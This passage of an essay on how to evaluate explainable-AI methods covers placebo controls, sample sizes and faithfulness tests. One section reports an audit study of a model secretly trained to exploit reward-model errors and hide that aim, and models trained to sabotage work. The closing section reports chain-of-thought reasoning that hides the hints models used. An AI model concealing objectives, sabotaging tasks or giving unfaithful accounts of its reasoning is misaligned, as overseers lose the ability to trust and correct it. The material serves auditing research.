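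The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the purchase details. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations to the score recovered part of the lost accuracy. A researcher who had compared only the score with and without explanations would have called the explanations a success, even though the analysts were more accurate without the score or the explanations.

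Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it with the same shop and analysts but new purchases. They also made several changes to bring the experiment closer to the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that either the score or the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
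| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy | Money lost through errors |
| Analysts' options | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

The share of purchases that are fraudulent can reverse a result even if the analysts behave the same way. Suppose an explanation makes them more suspicious, so that they catch 75% of frauds instead of 60%, but also block 18% of honest purchases instead of 10%. Accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5% if half of the purchases are fraudulent, but falls from 85.5% to 81% if only 15% are.

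Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal, which a shop would not. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

PDR = [ Σ<sub>honest, blocked</sub> (*β* + *δλ*) *v* + Σ<sub>fraud, accepted</sub> *αv* ] / Σ<sub>honest</sub> (1 + *λ*) *v*

Here *v* is the value of a purchase and *λ* is the customer's likely future spending, as a multiple of *v*. Blocking an honest customer loses the sale with probability *β* and the customer's future spending with probability *δ*. Accepting a fraudulent purchase costs *α* times its value.

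For example, let *β* be 0.5, *δ* 0.2 and *λ* 3, so that blocking an honest purchase costs 1.1 times its value. If the honest purchases add up to $10,000, the possible revenue is $40,000. An analyst whose only mistake is blocking a $1,000 purchase costs the shop $1,100, or 2.75% of the possible revenue. One who wrongly blocks five $20 purchases makes five times as many mistakes but costs the shop only $110, or about 0.3%.

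The second study is better evidence on whether the shop should buy these explanations. But because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the two studies which change removed the benefit. Measuring money can also make a real effect harder to detect, since a few expensive purchases can dominate the total. Both studies used the same three analysts, so reviewing more purchases gives more precise estimates for those three, but not for fraud analysts in general. The second study also included random and irrelevant explanations as a kind of placebo control.

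### Finding a planted flaw in a language model

Auditors also use explanations to make decisions, but about the model itself. In Hullman and colleagues' simulated audit, a language model played the auditor. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Samuel Marks, with human auditors. One group of researchers secretly trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also learned to conceal its aim of exploiting these errors.

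Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model, and three of them discovered its objective. These three could use sparse autoencoders, the tool from the simulated audit, but they could also search the training data and test the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The experiment shows that people can find a hidden objective with these tools, which is more than most studies of interpretability tools have shown. It doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals, and the teams differed in their members and methods. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. To measure the autoencoders'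 contribution, researchers would have to randomly assign many teams to work with or without them and give every team the same training data.

That experiment is now easier to run because *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a similar model and its training data for testing audit methods. Anthropic has since trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and used them in another blind audit. Testing with more flaws makes the results less dependent on one peculiar case, but auditors who know that someone has planted a flaw may search harder than they would in an ordinary audit.

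### What a null result rules out

Supporters of an explanation method can object that decisions depend on much more than the explanation. If loan officers do no better with a feature attribution, the cause could be a cluttered screen, a lack of time, or advice so good that there was little left to improve. The evidence supports this objection. Showing people a route through a maze as a drawn line reduced over-reliance, but giving them the same route as a list of directions did not. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

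Changing the interface also has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which making people think before they saw an explanation reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would have missed the drop in reliance on right advice.

A null result therefore applies to an explanation as it was used by the people in the study, with the advice and screen they were given. How much it rules out also depends on its precision. The averages and standard deviations that Bansal and colleagues report for beer reviews suggest that highlighting words changed accuracy by between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about half a point. That is good evidence against a useful improvement in that task. Finding no significant effect with three fraud analysts is much weaker evidence. Hullman and colleagues'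 rational benchmark shows whether there was any room for improvement.

But a method's supporters could blame the conditions after every failed study, because there is always another screen or group of users to try. They should say which conditions would make the explanation work, and then test them, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with the mazes. Until someone does this for loans, the bank has no reason to pay for an explanation that didn't help its officers, whatever the cause.

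The method's inventor has less reason to abandon it, because the officers' decisions don't show whether the explanation described the model faithfully or whether it would help someone with a different job. It might still help an auditor discover that the model penalises a religion, but testing this would require a different experiment, with auditors and a model whose bias the researchers already know.

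## Choosing controls, participants and sample size

Suppose the bank runs its prediction test, and loan officers who trained with feature attributions correctly predict 74% of the model's decisions, against 66% for officers who trained without them. The first group may have done better because the attributions taught them something about the model, or because having a chart beside each application made them study the file for longer. To separate these effects, the bank can add a third group whose charts look the same but carry no information about the model. If this group scores 71%, the content of the attributions accounts for three points of the eight-point difference.

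The third group's charts are placebo explanations. Researchers use four main kinds of comparison group, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The total effect of showing the explanation | Whether the content mattered |
| Placebo explanation | The effect of the content | Whether the placebo itself helped or did harm |
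| Explanation written by a person | How close the method comes to human help | Whether the person explained the model or only the task |
| Rival method | Which method works better | Whether either is better than nothing |

Researchers should use human explanations carefully because people often explain the task instead of the model. For example, a colleague's note that applicants with short credit histories often default could help a loan officer choose borrowers even if the model ignores credit history.

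### A photocopier and an empty reason

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

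| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a request and ignore what the reason says, but the evidence is thin. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason's effect on small favours was 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which is only just statistically significant. The difference between its effects on small and big favours was also 33 points, but with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be chance. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

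Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more photocopier experiments with somewhat different wording and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which any reason works as well as a real one.

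A placebo control is worth including regardless of the photocopier result. If empty explanations have no effect, the placebo group will do about as well as the group with no explanation, and the researchers will learn that the form of the explanation didn't matter.

### Placebo explanations of AI

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested placebo explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebos, such as a note that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm needed them. The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was.

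| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad it recommended for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues only describe these results, because groups of ten are too small for much further analysis. All the participants had a background in IT, and the app had no working algorithm for even the "real" explanations to describe. The placebo explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is a reason to choose that meal whether or not the promise counts as an explanation.

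*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included a placebo in a study of 796 online workers. Each worker saw ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. All the new listings were in New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Bar charts showed which features each model relied on, but one group of workers saw random bars as the placebo. Ridge and lasso regression, in the table, are simple models whose own weights serve as the explanation.

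| What the bars showed | Correct choices, basic features | Correct choices, eight extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so without the placebo group, SHAP's best score would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points. People shown random bars scored 60.2% on the same features, so the gain over the placebo group was about nine points. The screen also displayed each model's error on the example listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers who had no better information chose the model with the smaller error. That strategy would be right for five pairs out of ten with the basic features and six out of ten with the extra ones, almost exactly what the placebo group scored.

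The comparison between methods is less well controlled, because each method explained a different pair of models. With the extra features, the two models that SHAP explained scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the paper's measure of accuracy, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. People with SHAP scores may have done better partly because their models were easier to tell apart.

### Satisfied by an empty explanation

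In a December 2025 experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* by Shymanski, Brue and Sen used a placebo to check whether satisfaction ratings can detect an empty explanation. The study asked 189 online workers in the United States at what age imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone saw the best age after each of ten practice cases, and one group of 63 saw nothing else. A second group also read placebos, such as a statement that filing at 70 would pay this person the most. The third group instead read why that age was best, for example that the person would live long enough to make it worth waiting for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

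The group with real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 for the group with none and 3.05 for the placebo group. Yet the groups with real and placebo explanations were about equally satisfied with the "AI agent" that gave them. Satisfaction was almost unrelated to people's errors (*r* = −.07).

According to the paper's abstract, real explanations significantly beat both other conditions on objective measures. But they led to significantly fewer test errors only when compared with the placebo. The difference from no explanation was not significant for errors (*p* = .073), although it was for the bonus participants earned for accuracy (*p* = .036). The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, to describe a pension calculator, so the experiment shows what a good explanation can do but not whether any XAI method can produce one.

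The real explanations had an advantage of 0.53 years over the placebo, but 0.18 of that came from the placebo group doing worse than people with no explanation. That shortfall may be due to chance, but a placebo can do harm. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

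A harmful placebo makes the real explanation look better than it is. Shymanski and colleagues therefore think random or misleading explanations are generally unsuitable as baselines. But in an earlier study of deceptive reviews, a random heatmap helped people nearly as much as the real one, so it is hard to know in advance whether a placebo will help or harm. Researchers can find out by including both a placebo group and a group with no explanation.

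### How many people a study needs

The required sample size depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they compare two groups' accuracy in a prediction test, and want an 80% chance (80% power) of a statistically significant result if the true difference is *δ*. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

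where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.17,

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0289 / 0.0025 ≈ 182

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the required sample size. Comparisons with a placebo group can therefore require many more participants, because the effect of an explanation's content may be much smaller than its total effect. With the same standard deviation, the bank needs 71 officers per group to detect the eight-point difference between attributions and no explanation, but 504 per group to detect the three-point difference between attributions and the placebo.

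Few of the studies described so far had 182 people in a group. Eiband and colleagues had ten, and Buçinca and colleagues had 19 who saw advice without explanations. The heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues had about 50 per group, the retirement experiment had 63, and Bansal and colleagues had about 100. These studies used different measures, so 182 isn't the right target for all of them. For example, Baer and colleagues looked for a difference of 0.10, for which the formula gives 46 people per group.

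With 50 people per group, a true difference of 0.05 would produce a significant result only about 31% of the time. An observed difference would have to be at least 0.067 to be significant, so every study that detected the effect would overestimate it. If journals preferred significant results, readers would mostly see these overestimates.

Longer tests reduce the number of participants needed, but only up to a point. If the average score is 70% on a test of 20 items, luck on individual items accounts for about a third of the variance in scores. The rest comes from real differences between people, which a longer test doesn't reduce. Quadrupling the test to 80 items would reduce the required sample from 182 per group to about 137.

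In a within-subjects design, each person works under every condition, so differences between people affect the comparison less. If a person's scores with and without explanations correlate at 0.5, the study needs 91 people in total, compared with 364 in a between-subjects design, where each person works under one condition. But a loan officer who has learned from attributions that the model penalises debt will still know this when working without them. Varying the order of the conditions balances out practice and fatigue, but doesn't undo what people have learned. Within-subjects designs therefore suit ratings and decisions about separate cases better than tests of what people learn from an explanation.

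### Claiming that two explanations work equally well

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two explanations are equally good, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. To claim equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then run two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is below the upper bound and above the lower bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds.

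Shymanski and colleagues used this method to show that placebos were no better than no explanation. They treated differences in error of less than half a year as negligible, and the two groups passed the test (*p* = .036). From the reported statistics, the placebo group's error could have been up to about 0.47 years worse. But real explanations improved on no explanation by only 0.35 years, so by the same standard their benefit would be negligible too. A bound is only useful if the researchers can explain why a smaller difference wouldn't matter.

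The claim that people found real and placebo explanations equally satisfying is also weaker than it sounds. Satisfaction with the agent barely passed the equivalence test (*p* = .048). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people noticed that the real explanations helped more.

Researchers should choose the bound before they see the data, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that gives the result they want. The same goes for the main measure, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. Preregistration means recording these choices publicly in advance. In the photocopier experiment, for example, when small and big favours are pooled, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason and 50% with an empty one, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of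 11. A significant effect appears only when the favours are analysed separately. Langer and colleagues report that they had predicted this pattern, and a preregistration would have let readers verify that.

### Experts, crowd workers and their language models

Recruiting hundreds of people online is much easier than recruiting hundreds of loan officers. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. The intended users were all lay people in 69% of the studies, and all experts in a domain such as medicine or law in only 6%.

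Crowd workers are suitable for studying how people in general read a chart, but they are poor substitutes for loan officers if the claim is about lending. Expertise can also change the effect of a placebo explanation. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, irrelevant neuroscience impressed novices but not experts, so a test on novices could overstate how much an empty explanation would sway a professional.

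Even a "lay" sample may include people who already know how to read a heatmap. In 107 of the 152 lay-user studies in the review, there was no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. Participants' knowledge of the task also matters. Shymanski and colleagues chose a pension task partly because few people know the best age to claim a pension, whereas participants in their earlier chess experiment varied more in prior knowledge.

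Attention checks are questions that anyone reading carefully will get right, such as one that tells participants to select "disagree". They catch people who click at random, but excluding people who fail a check after seeing an explanation can bias the results. Suppose a confusing explanation makes a third of its readers give up or fail a check, and the researchers exclude them. The remaining readers will be more able or more patient than the comparison group, so the confusing explanation may look helpful. Researchers can avoid this by excluding people only for what they did before they saw an explanation, and by reporting how many dropped out of each group afterwards.

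These checks offer little protection against participants who paste the questions into a language model, because a language model will usually pass them. The study would then partly measure how well the language model uses the explanation. Hase and colleagues took a language model's place in a prediction test and found that the language model wasn't a good stand-in for a person. Pasting could also bias a comparison between explanation methods, since written reasons are easier to paste than an unlabeled heatmap.

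Paying a bonus for accuracy gives people a reason both to try harder and to cheat. Participants in the retirement experiment could have used the pension calculator behind it, which is free online, but average errors of two and a half years or more suggest that few did. Researchers can set time limits, block pasting and ask participants whether they had help, with no penalty for saying yes. For a small study that will guide an important decision, it may be safer to watch people do the task in person.

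### What people in different cultures want explained

In nearly all of these studies, where participants live could also affect the results. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, by Peters and Carman (2024), draws on psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain people's behaviour by their character, attitudes or beliefs. People in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China were more likely to mention outside factors, such as social norms or economic circumstances. For example, someone could say that a nurse is helping a patient because she wants to or because her job requires it. Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations are like the first explanation, because they cite factors inside the model, and that many people might prefer explanations that refer to the system's task, social rules or other users.

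They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. The analogy is also loose. They would classify "Your debts are 45% of your income" as internal because it reports a factor the model used, but for Bob it describes his circumstances, not anyone's state of mind. Other findings they cite apply more directly. In some experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, so a bank that tested the length of its letters only in Ohio could easily choose the wrong length for customers in Seoul.

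Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies and found that most had tested only Western populations and had not considered cultural differences, but still drew conclusions about people in general.

### What published studies leave out

Of the 220 studies in the 2023 review by Peters and Carman, 88% gave no reason for their sample size, even though the review counted a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies as a reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, the kind of calculation that gave 182 above. Studies that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples.

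They also found that 68% of the papers stated broader conclusions than their participants justified. A single sentence in the present tense could be enough for a paper to count, such as "Explanations lead people to view errors as less serious" instead of "explanations led participants to view errors as less serious." Many of the 68% were therefore probably just carelessly worded.

Peters and Carman report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (*p* = .061). But when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, the relationship became significant (*p* = .027), while its estimated strength changed little (from .17 to .21). Papers with broader conclusions may well have slightly larger samples. But a larger sample wouldn't justify most of those conclusions, because recruiting more American crowd workers doesn't make a sample more representative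 of Korean radiologists.

In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. They report that most of the studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or placebo, did not discuss their limitations, and could not be reproduced. They also report that the participants and settings in most studies bore little resemblance to the real ones they were meant to represent. They conclude that the field doesn't know how valuable its methods are.

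*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tests of their actual understanding. A placebo effect could produce this pattern, and studies without a placebo group can't rule it out.

### A checklist for reading a study

- **Measure:** Did participants rate the explanation, predict the model or make a decision, and does the paper claim only what that task can show?
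- **Controls:** Was there a group with no explanation, and one with a placebo? How did those two groups compare with each other?
- **Fair comparison:** Did every group see the same model, cases and screen, apart from the explanation?
- **Source of the explanations:** Did an XAI method produce them, or did the researchers write them by hand?
- **Participants:** Are they the people the explanation is for? Did the researchers ask what they already knew about AI and about the task?
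- **Exclusions:** How many people did the researchers drop from each group, and did they do so before or after those people saw an explanation?
- **Sample size:** What is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and could the study have detected it?
- **Claims of no difference:** Does the confidence interval rule out a difference that would matter, or did the study merely fail to find one?
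- **Openness:** Did the researchers register their plan in advance, and can others obtain the questions, explanations and data?
- **Scope:** Do the conclusions extend to tasks, professions or countries that the study didn't include?

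## Measures that need no participants

A bank could satisfy every item on that checklist and still send Bob a false reason. A loan officer who wrongly believes that the model rejects renters may still predict most of its decisions, so officers can score well on a prediction test even when the reasons are false. To find the error, someone has to compare the reasons with the model, which the officers can't do because they can't inspect it.

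People can't make up for this by looking carefully. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), researchers trained image models and knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more to each model's output. Fifty online workers studied heatmaps and chose the concept they thought was more important. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Much of the problem was in the heatmaps themselves, because whenever one of the two methods for making them conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one.

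Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a heatmap can look sensible without describing the model at all. One of the checks replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers and produces the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it never showed what the network had learned. Some popular methods failed, and the paper compares them to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird will probably think that the model relied on the bird.

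### Keeping opinions out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility and without human judgement. They also reject scoring explanations against what people marked as important, since a faithful explanation of a wrong output should not match those markings. They would apply the same tests to models said to be simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, because that claim also needs checking. To show what is at stake, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

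A test without participants still needs something to compare the explanation with, and there is no agreed description of a network's "reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they report without endorsing. The failures in the last column of the table are hypothetical examples.

| Assumption | Test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same decisions reason in the same way | Two such models should get the same explanation | Two loan models reject the same people, one for their debts and one for their credit union |
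| A model that treats similar inputs alike reasons about them alike | Explanations of near-identical applications should match | The model checks debts if accounts average under 80 months and income otherwise, and rejects one applicant at 79 months and another at 81 |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Removing the important parts should change the output | The model rejects anyone with high debts or young accounts, and Bob has both |

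Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail faithfulness tests in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input than show again that it isn't perfectly faithful.

### Removing what the explanation highlights

The third assumption underlies the most common test. Suppose the bank's model gives Bob's application a 90% probability of belonging in the "reject" class, and a feature attribution names his debts and the age of his accounts as the main reasons. The researcher replaces those two values with the average applicant's and runs the model again. The probability falls to 35%. She then restores Bob's two values, replaces everything else with averages, and gets 80%. These results give two standard scores:

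comprehensiveness = *p*(everything) − *p*(everything except the highlighted features) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = *p*(everything) − *p*(only the highlighted features) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A feature attribution can be tested by measuring how far the model's predicted probability drops when the highest-ranked features are removed, and how far it drops when only those features are kept. A large drop in the first test and a small one in the second suggest that the attribution picked features the model relied on. The researcher should also remove the same number of features at random. If removing the two highest-ranked features lowers the probability from 95% to 40%, but removing two random features does too, the drop is not evidence that the attribution picked the right features.

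The scores depend on what "removing" means. If she sets Bob's debts to zero instead of the average, he becomes an unusually good applicant, and the probability might fall to 10% for that reason alone. Deleting pixels from a photograph causes a similar problem, because it leaves holes that the training photographs may not have contained. The test can also miss real causes. If the model rejects anyone with high debts or young accounts, and Bob has both, removing only his debts changes nothing, even though they were enough to get him rejected.

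Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a more fundamental problem, which is that an attribution can pass the removal test and still mislead people. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to work out how far a patient's reading is above normal. Suppose, as an invented example, that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. An 80-year-old with a reading of 140 is exactly normal. If the researcher replaces her age with the average of 50, the model calculates a normal pressure of 125 and an excess of 15. Its predictions get worse, so an attribution that highlights age passes the test as faithful. But a doctor who sees "age" highlighted may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

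Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It improves a prediction without being informative about the answer by itself. In the paper's simplest example, the model sees two numbers, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and has to recover a hidden value *Y* that is unrelated to *X*<sub>2</sub>:

*X*<sub>1</sub> = *Y* − *X*<sub>2</sub>, so the best model computes *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y*

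Both inputs get a weight of 1, but the model's output is statistically independent of *X*<sub>2</sub>, since *X*<sub>2</sub> cancels out. It is therefore defensible to say either that the model bases its output on *X*<sub>2</sub> or that it doesn't.

### The case for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues think that such disputes arise because explanation methods don't solve a stated problem. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights is correct by definition. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing and testing a method.

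They propose one such requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature that receives a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target, the real-world fact that the model is meant to predict. Many popular methods lack it, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. A removal test can't reveal this failure because, like these methods, it doesn't account for how the inputs are related to each other.

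The property suits a scientist looking for possible causes of a disease, but it suits other users less well. An engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors, as Haufe and colleagues accept. For an auditor, suppressors make the evidence ambiguous. Suppose members of one religion make regular donations that the bank's software records as debt payments. A model could use religion to subtract the donations and so treat these applicants like everyone else. An attribution that lists religion would be true, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the model was discriminating or correcting for discrimination.

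Haufe and colleagues also admit that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what its users want. They suggest settling this in teams that include those users. Someone therefore still has to judge what an explanation is for, as with Hullman and colleagues' decision problems, but formalisation makes that judgement explicit so that others can object to it.

### Comparing with a known answer

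A researcher can avoid guessing what the right explanation is by building it into the data. She might take brain scans, add artificial lesions to half of them, and train a model to sort the scans into two classes. If the model succeeds on new scans, she produces heatmaps and measures how much of the highlighting falls on the lesions. Haufe and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind, along with a set of texts for testing explanations of gender classification. In their prediction test, Baer and colleagues also set the classification rule themselves.

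Setting the rule matters because planting a feature in the data doesn't determine how a trained model will use it. Suppose a lesion covers 50 pixels, and the model has learned to recognise it by the 20 pixels along its edge. A faithful heatmap would highlight only those 20 and miss 60% of the lesion, so it would score lower than a less faithful one that highlighted the whole lesion. The researcher can check which pixels the model uses by erasing only the edge and then only the centre, though this brings back the difficulties of the removal test.

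The other limitation is that artificial lesions are simpler than most of what a hospital's model has to learn. Haufe and colleagues say that no benchmark can cover every real setting, and they value these tests mainly for exposing bad methods. If a method can't find a lesion that a researcher inserted, a hospital has little reason to trust it to find real ones.

### Do automatic scores predict what helps people?

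Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that measures without participants could eventually replace experiments on people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested three common scores for heatmaps. They showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with an image classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap or three similar photographs from the chosen class. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

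| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday objects and animals | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the unrelated program | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The real heatmaps were no more useful than the unrelated one, which served as a placebo. The similar photographs helped with everyday images but misled people about dogs, probably because lay people can't tell closely related breeds apart.

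The three automatic scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with participants' accuracy on the same images. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlations were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation means that the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

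This result counts against the three scores but is little evidence about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scores based on human-drawn boxes, since a faithful heatmap for a model that recognises huskies by the snow should fall outside the box around the dog. The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they can't show whether explanations with good scores help people catch its mistakes. The study guaranteed only two viewers for each image and explanation. With two viewers, accuracy on an image can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and that much noise would weaken any correlation.

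Colin and colleagues, who did use a removal test, also found no positive link between the score and how much people learned about the model. In M4, a 2023 benchmark cited in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with each other and could rank the same methods in contradictory orders. A developer can therefore report whichever score favours their own method.

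### Counting changes in a counterfactual

Liedeker and colleagues asked whether automatic scores can at least predict ratings. They generated 991 valid counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate people's obesity level, or detect heart disease, and chose a varied sample of 85 for the study. A typical counterfactual might show that the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if its smell had been different. The 167 people they recruited online each rated 12 counterfactuals on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

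The team then computed seven standard scores, such as how many features the counterfactual changes and how far it is from the original. Across all 85, six of the scores had almost no correlation with the average rating (|*r*| < 0.1). The seventh, the "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the counterfactual is to its new class than to any other class.

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several scores correlated negatively with ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were positive, from 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease none were significant. The team also tried all 127 possible combinations of scores in several kinds of statistical model, but on average each kind predicted new ratings less accurately than always guessing the mean.

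Liedeker and colleagues may have misread the direction of the negative correlations, which they interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If a low number still meant a good rating in the analysis, participants preferred counterfactuals with more changes. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

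The study had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so within a dataset it could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. The team reasonably argues that a score with a much weaker correlation would be useless as a substitute for asking people. But the 85 counterfactuals all came from a single method, and their average ratings were very similar, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale. Scores might do better at separating good explanations from terrible ones.

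### When a model explains itself

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can differ from the actual process. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models used chains of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. For instance, if A is the right answer to every worked example in a prompt, a model may pick A for the next question and justify the choice only by the subject matter.

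The usual test of whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer is to ask it a question without a hint, then again with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. She must also repeat the question without the hint, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. In 2025, Anthropic ran tests of this kind on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

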